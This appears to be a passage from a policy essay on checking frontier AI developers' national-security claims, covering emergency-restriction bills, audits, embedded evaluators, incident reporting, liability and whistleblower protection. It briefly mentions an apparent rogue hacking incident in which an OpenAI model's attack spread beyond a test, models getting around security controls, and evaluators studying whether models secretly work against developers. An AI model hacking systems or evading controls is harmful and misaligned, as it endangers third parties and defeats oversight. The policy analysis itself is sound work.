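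The FRONTIER Act has stronger requirements for recording reasons. Every order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction, both of which were missing in June. A final order would also need a written finding that states its factual basis. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show the company all the information behind the order and prove that the evidence was adequate. But the Secretary could appoint the hearing officer, so a judge would be the first independent person to review the order.

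That judge might come too late. If Lutnick had used the bill's powers in June, he could have issued a provisional order and lifted it after 18 days, before any court could ask whether the evidence justified it. The public would have seen his decision to lift the order, but not necessarily the order itself. If he had let it lapse after 45 days, he wouldn't have had to publish anything. Requiring him to publish provisional orders, with secrets removed, would fix this without slowing him down.

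The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to stop them from using another law with weaker safeguards. But an official could still use export controls by saying that the danger was smaller, or that the real concern was Chinese military intelligence.

One of Anthropic's main arguments in June was that other AI models could find the same flaws. That argument might not have worked under the bill, which excludes dangers from information that people can already get elsewhere, but only if the other source isn't a general-purpose AI model.

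The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. The emergency powers would not cover a smaller model, even if it were very good at hacking.

The AI Kill Switch Act would let a company go to court sooner, but it mostly allows the government to act after something has gone wrong. Fable 5's bypass had caused no known incident, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered it. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI could argue that it wouldn't cover the Hugging Face attack, although the attack spread far beyond the test. The bill has no time limit, which is a serious flaw given what happened with secret patents.

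Under both bills, some of the material that companies submit would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. That may encourage companies to be frank, but it would leave outsiders more dependent on the government's summaries.

Neither bill had moved far by the autumn. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on that bill since the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a hearing in November and that the bill could be part of a package ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Both bills lapse in January if they haven't become law. Senate negotiators were also drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

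The Center for American Progress calls the two House bills early attempts. It wants disclosure and court review to apply whichever law officials use, which would deal with the loophole in the FRONTIER Act. It also suggests letting Congress override a restriction. That would require passing a law, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of one or both houses without sending the measure to the president. A president who supported the restriction could veto the law, and Congress would then need a two-thirds vote in each house to override the veto.

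### Do more readers mean more leaks?

Intelligence officials can reasonably object that every extra reader might leak. How much reviewers raise the risk, proportionally, depends on how many people already know the secret. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking it in a year (an invented figure). If 200 people know the secret, the chance of at least one leak is 18.1%, and adding five reviewers raises it to 18.5%. If only ten people know, the same five reviewers raise it from 1.0% to 1.5%, an increase of half. Reviewers should therefore see most of the evidence routinely, but see the NSA's most closely held tools only when a decision depends on them.

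The president can already limit notice of a covert operation to eight senior members of Congress in extraordinary cases, though he normally informs the full intelligence committees.

The worst known leaks of recent years mostly came from people with routine access to classified information. Chelsea Manning was an army analyst, Edward Snowden was an NSA contractor, and Jack Teixeira served in the Air National Guard. But people in oversight jobs can leak too. In 2018, the Senate Intelligence Committee's former head of security pleaded guilty to lying to the FBI about his contacts with reporters.

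The risk of delay is a better reason to postpone a review than to skip it. Officials can restrict a model immediately and let the independent reader start afterwards, as courts do when they freeze a suspect's bank account before hearing from the owner. A review before a planned launch is harder to arrange, because each extra week costs the developer sales. A research centre could save time by running the benchmark itself instead of waiting for the NSA's staff to run it.

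The table applies the four tests to each check.

| Check | Known decision-maker | Recorded reason | Independent reader | Power to correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 alone | Yes | Not required | No | No |
| Company briefing to Congress | No | No | No, the company chooses the evidence | Only if Congress acts |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Yes | If officials testify or hand it over | Yes, if members get the secret files | Yes, but slowly |
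| Courts, under current law | Yes | Depends on the statute | Yes, but often after hearing one side | Yes, for restrictions but not clearances |
| Inspector general | Yes | Can check that one exists | Yes, unless the president fires them | No |
| GAO audit | Yes | Can check that one exists | Yes, if the agency cooperates | No |
| Freedom-of-information request | Sometimes | Sometimes | A judge, if the requester sues | No |
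| NSA review of cryptography papers | Yes | As far as secrecy allowed | Yes, a cleared panel | Yes, the researcher could publish |
| Secrecy orders on inventions | Partly | Partly | Very little | Weak |
| Research-centre proposal | Yes | Yes, in a secret report | Independent of developers, but not of the Pentagon | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, but a judge may come too late | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Yes, in a report to Congress | Yes, a court | Yes |

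## What should a company owe the public when it makes such a claim?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, California law already required it to publish a report on the model and barred it from making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But no law required the company to publish a false-alarm rate, compare the model with cheaper tools, or let an outsider pick which of the thousands of reported flaws to check.

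### Publish the evidence in a standard form

The least demanding duty is to publish evidence that readers can compare across companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model. Its main duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that summarises their tests for catastrophic risk and how far outsiders took part. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027.

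Both laws let companies redact what they publish. In California, a company may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

Anthropic's 244-page system card probably met the California standard, but critics still couldn't find the numbers they wanted. A standard form for national-security claims could require the number of attempts, the false-alarm rate, the result for the best existing tool on the same budget, and a release date for anything the company is withholding. In April, Anthropic would have had to answer "not yet known" to some of these, since outside reviewers had read only 198 of its reports. Those answers might have made headline writers more careful about using the word "thousands".

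### Give outside testers access

No US law requires developers to let outsiders test a model before release. CAISI gets access through voluntary agreements, and UK AISI tested Mythos Preview because Anthropic allowed it.

The European Commission has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on the European market. It can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission must keep trade secrets and security-sensitive material confidential, so the public may learn little from an investigation. The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national-security purposes.

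These powers came too late for the April announcement. A tester with a right of access could have run the equal-budget comparison that is still missing from the argument over AISLE's results.

### Submit to an audit

A test shows what a model did on some tasks. An audit also examines whether the company described its tests honestly and follows its own safety rules. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues define an audit in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". Some of them work for organisations that would carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a professional interest in the idea.

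One proposal would let auditors see inside the model, study how the company trained it, read the records of its safety decisions, and interview staff. Auditors would also see how the company divides its computing power, which could have settled the dispute over whether Anthropic had enough chips to give more organisations Mythos Preview. An auditor could also have drawn a random sample from all the flaws the model reported, including those Anthropic had not yet sent to its contractors.

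Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, at the company's offices and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The public would get a shortened report, and the board and sometimes regulators would get the full report.

The more an auditor accepted without checking, the less readers should trust the audit. The paper therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

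| Level | What it involves | Can anyone do it now? |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice, relying heavily on information from the company | Yes, and the paper recommends it as the baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a look at the whole organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted, and a wider range of systems and processes | Not yet |
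| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

For now, even a good audit can't rule out that a company has fooled its auditor. It also can't fix a weak test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to learn much from results about settings other than those in which researchers tested the model. An auditor can confirm that a company ran its cyber tests as described, but those tests may still be poor evidence of what the model can do against well-defended networks.

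Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. An audit of Mythos Preview's early checkpoint, for example, shouldn't have reassured anyone about the stronger version that partners received.

### Who pays the auditor?

An auditor who depends on a developer for next year's fee has a reason to be lenient. The paper's remedies include disclosing financial ties, using standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and requiring people to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. It also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that oversees accounting firms, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

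Good experimental evidence suggests that these arrangements matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund, and rechecked some of their readings. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory falsely, and that the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't credit the payment method alone. A pollution reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI model.

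Anthropic accepts part of this argument. It is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but says that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also has a large business helping clients use AI models, including Claude, so a harsh report could hurt its own sales.

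Legislators have started to require audits. Illinois' SB 315 calls for annual audits from 2028. In California, SB 813 covers independent organisations that would verify AI companies' safety measures, and AB 1405 covers standards for AI auditors. Standards make audits more trustworthy but don't by themselves require a company to be audited.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside an AI company, with access like an employee's, but doesn't answer to the company. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to bring such evaluators into Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies also accepted that the evaluators should be free to publish, which Amodei described as "without editorial control" and OpenAI as "editorial independence".

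Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous in negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic softened its position within days and announced an agreement with METR on 15 October.

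OpenAI announced four partners in November. The table compares Anthropic's agreement with METR to OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, a group that studies whether models secretly work against their developers. The details come from Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo's terms.

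| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring records |
| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Whatever falls outside the agreed scope |
| Veto over findings | None on risks, incidents and practices | None merely because a finding is unfavourable |
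| Redactions | Narrowly defined, and METR can question them publicly | Confidential information, including evidence, but Apollo can explain the effect |
| What staff say | METR had proposed private interviews | Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

Anthropic's terms with METR are closer than OpenAI's terms with its evaluators to what the two chief executives promised. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI chose credible partners but hasn't met Altman's commitment to employee-level access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff the evaluators meet and, in many cases, approve each member of the evaluators' teams. Transluce, one of OpenAI's partners, has only six weeks for its assessment, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

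Anthropic gives its other evaluators less freedom than it gives METR. It is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. That chapter is much closer to a national-security claim than most of what embedded evaluators study, so SecureBio has the most relevant job but the weakest right to report its findings. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

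OpenAI's first assessments also wouldn't test its claim that Astra can break into "many" well-protected systems. They focus on two other important questions, whether models follow their developers' intentions and whether safeguards catch those that don't.

Companies have reasons to limit access. A reviewer could take a training method to a rival or have it stolen. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a trade secret can also be evidence of danger. If a company trained a model on hacking exercises, for instance, both its rivals and anyone trying to assess the model would want to know which ones.

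In an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others say evaluators should have the same access as senior staff, speak to employees one to one, report directly to the board, and have no other significant business with the developer. They also want evaluators protected from retaliatory lawsuits and from losing their funding over an unflattering report. Accenture would probably fail the condition about other business.

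A company can also let its arrangement with an evaluator expire. None of the public terms require Anthropic or OpenAI to renew access after a harsh report, and a developer that declined to renew would lose some trust but break no law. An evaluator who wants to come back next year may soften a finding without being asked. Only a legal duty to have an evaluator, together with a rule that the company needs a good reason to dismiss one, would remove that pressure.

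### Report incidents

California's SB 53 requires a developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to tell the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will require a report within 72 hours. California exempts the reports from its public-records law and will publish only anonymised summaries.

The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. In California, unauthorised access counts as a critical incident only if it involves the model's weights and someone dies or gets hurt, so Anthropic probably didn't have to report that an online group had accessed Mythos Preview without permission. A company that withholds a model because it could be dangerous if misused should have to report unauthorised access to it.

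### Answer legally for false statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models. The ban covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, and the state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time.

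Many national-security claims would fall outside this rule, because the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. For example, the rule wouldn't cover a claim that America would lose its lead over China if a model were stolen.

Consumer-protection law is broader. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements that would matter to a reasonable customer. In 2025, it acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate when testing found it was 53% accurate on general text. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deceptive statement, but it can order the company to stop and seek heavy penalties if the company disobeys. On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating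 Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, but the investigation is not evidence that any of them lied.

States have gone further. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the attorney general calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has found. Bonk's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 per violation. That would be negligible for OpenAI if a court counted one misleading post as one violation, but the maximum would be $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million Californian users.

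Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman in June, alleging fraudulent misrepresentation among other things (PPC Land, 2026). Both suits are about a company that allegedly made its products sound too safe. Consumer law would be harder to use against a company that made a model sound too dangerous, especially if hardly anyone could buy the model.

Investors can more easily sue over exaggeration. If a company's prospectus contains a materially false statement, people who bought the shares can usually sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. A false statement elsewhere, such as in a blog post about a new model, can also count as securities fraud, but then investors must show that the company knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In 2024, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined two investment firms a total of $400,000 for false claims about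 their use of AI.

A long list of risks doesn't fully protect a company from investor lawsuits. In 2021, an appeals court let investors sue Google's parent company over filings that warned of possible risks without mentioning a privacy flaw the company had already found. By the same reasoning, a developer whose models have broken into other companies' systems can't safely tell investors only that this might happen.

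Nobody has shown that Anthropic's main claims in April were false, so tougher liability might have changed only their wording. For example, a careful lawyer would have asked the company to put "we estimate" before "thousands".

### Let employees speak

Employees are often the only people who can tell that a public claim doesn't match the test results. SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A misleading statement about catastrophic risk violates the law, so these staff can also report exaggerated claims about that risk. The provision doesn't cover a salesperson who notices the same exaggeration, though other employment laws may help.

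Outside evaluators aren't on the list either. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired over how they had communicated with third-party evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. But an evaluator learns much less if employees are afraid to answer questions, so laws that require audits should also protect the people who talk to auditors.

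People can also report possible violations of federal securities law to the SEC, which bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop them. If their information leads to a large penalty, the SEC pays them a share of it.

An employee with a security clearance can't give classified information to a reporter, an uncleared auditor or a state attorney general, however alarming it is. Staff of intelligence agencies and their contractors can take an urgent concern to an inspector general and then, under a 1998 law, to the congressional intelligence committees. It is less clear whether a developer that only lends the NSA a model counts as a contractor.

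Only information that the government owns, produces or controls can be classified, so a company's own test results don't become classified just because the NSA ran similar tests. An employee could therefore report that the company had exaggerated its own scores, but not that the NSA's classified score was lower.

### Promise, law or purchase?

On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Its four layers of oversight are internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will work out the standards among themselves.

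Earlier that month, OpenAI had asked Congress for binding rules. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists its requests, which include common protocols for independent assessment, incident reporting, and a requirement that, before release, a model pass a test of whether it behaves as intended. OpenAI also wants companies to give prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls. This notice rule would have covered the Hugging Face attack, but not the incident in which people got into Mythos Preview.

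According to CNA, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed in May that the government review frontier models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities before release, and deny federal contracts to companies whose models fail.

| | White House accord | OpenAI's proposal | Americans for Responsible Innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | No | Yes, if Congress agrees | Yes |
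| Who checks? | An outside auditor or evaluator working with the company | Independent assessors using common protocols | CAISSI |
| Who is covered? | The six companies that signed | Models with certain capabilities | Developers that spend $100 million a year on computing for training, or earn $500 million a year from AI |
| What happens after a failure? | The board committee should see that the company fixes it | The model can't be released | The company can't get government contracts |

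The accord may still have some legal effect. A company that advertises its compliance but doesn't comply could face a deception case, as companies have for breaking their own privacy policies. OpenAI also cited the accord when it announced its evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. However, Altman had made his promise more than two weeks before he signed the accord.

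Denying contracts is a weak penalty for a company that sells mostly to businesses. Anthropic gave up its Pentagon agreement over two clauses. The threat would work better on a small defence supplier. Denying contracts would also add to the government's conflict of interest as both buyer and judge. Brundage and colleagues suggest a milder version, in which the government buys only from companies that undergo an independent audit, so someone other than the customer makes the judgment.

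### Would companies just stay silent?

A company may withhold a warning if it expects the warning to bring an audit, a lawsuit and hostile questions. California's lawsuit against OpenAI will worry company lawyers because the attorney general pointed out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

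Lawmakers can remove much of the incentive to stay silent about a danger by attaching duties to the model instead of the announcement. Suppose an audit costs $5 million (an invented figure). If only companies that announce a danger need an audit, a company can save $5 million by staying silent. Requiring an audit of every company with a model above some level of capability removes that saving. SB 53 already works roughly this way, because its reporting duties depend on the size of the model and the company.

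Companies would still have some incentive to stay quiet, since a warning can help a victim prove that the company knew of the danger. Aviation offers a partial solution, as American pilots who promptly report an accidental violation to a NASA-run system can usually avoid a penalty from the regulator. A similar rule could protect a developer that promptly and privately warns officials about its own model. It shouldn't protect the company from claims by people it injures, or a warning would become an easy way to escape liability.

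### Would the rules favour the largest companies?

Stanciuc commented on OpenAI's list that a company asking for regulation is usually asking for a particular kind. A $5 million audit would cost 0.025% of revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion, but 10% for one that brings in $50 million. A smaller developer might also have to wait for an audit, because few evaluators are experienced and the leading ones already work with Anthropic or OpenAI.

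Exempting small companies helps, and both SB 53 and the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal do this to some extent. But a small company can release a dangerous model, particularly if it builds on someone else's open weights. A better rule would require a cheap test of every new frontier model and a full audit only of those with alarming results. A company that makes a national-security claim about a smaller model could be asked for its evidence without having to set up a board committee first.

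A shared fund would also spread the cost more fairly. If both companies in the example paid 0.1% of their revenue, the larger would contribute $20 million and the smaller $50,000. The total would cover both audits twice over, and neither company would pay its own auditor.
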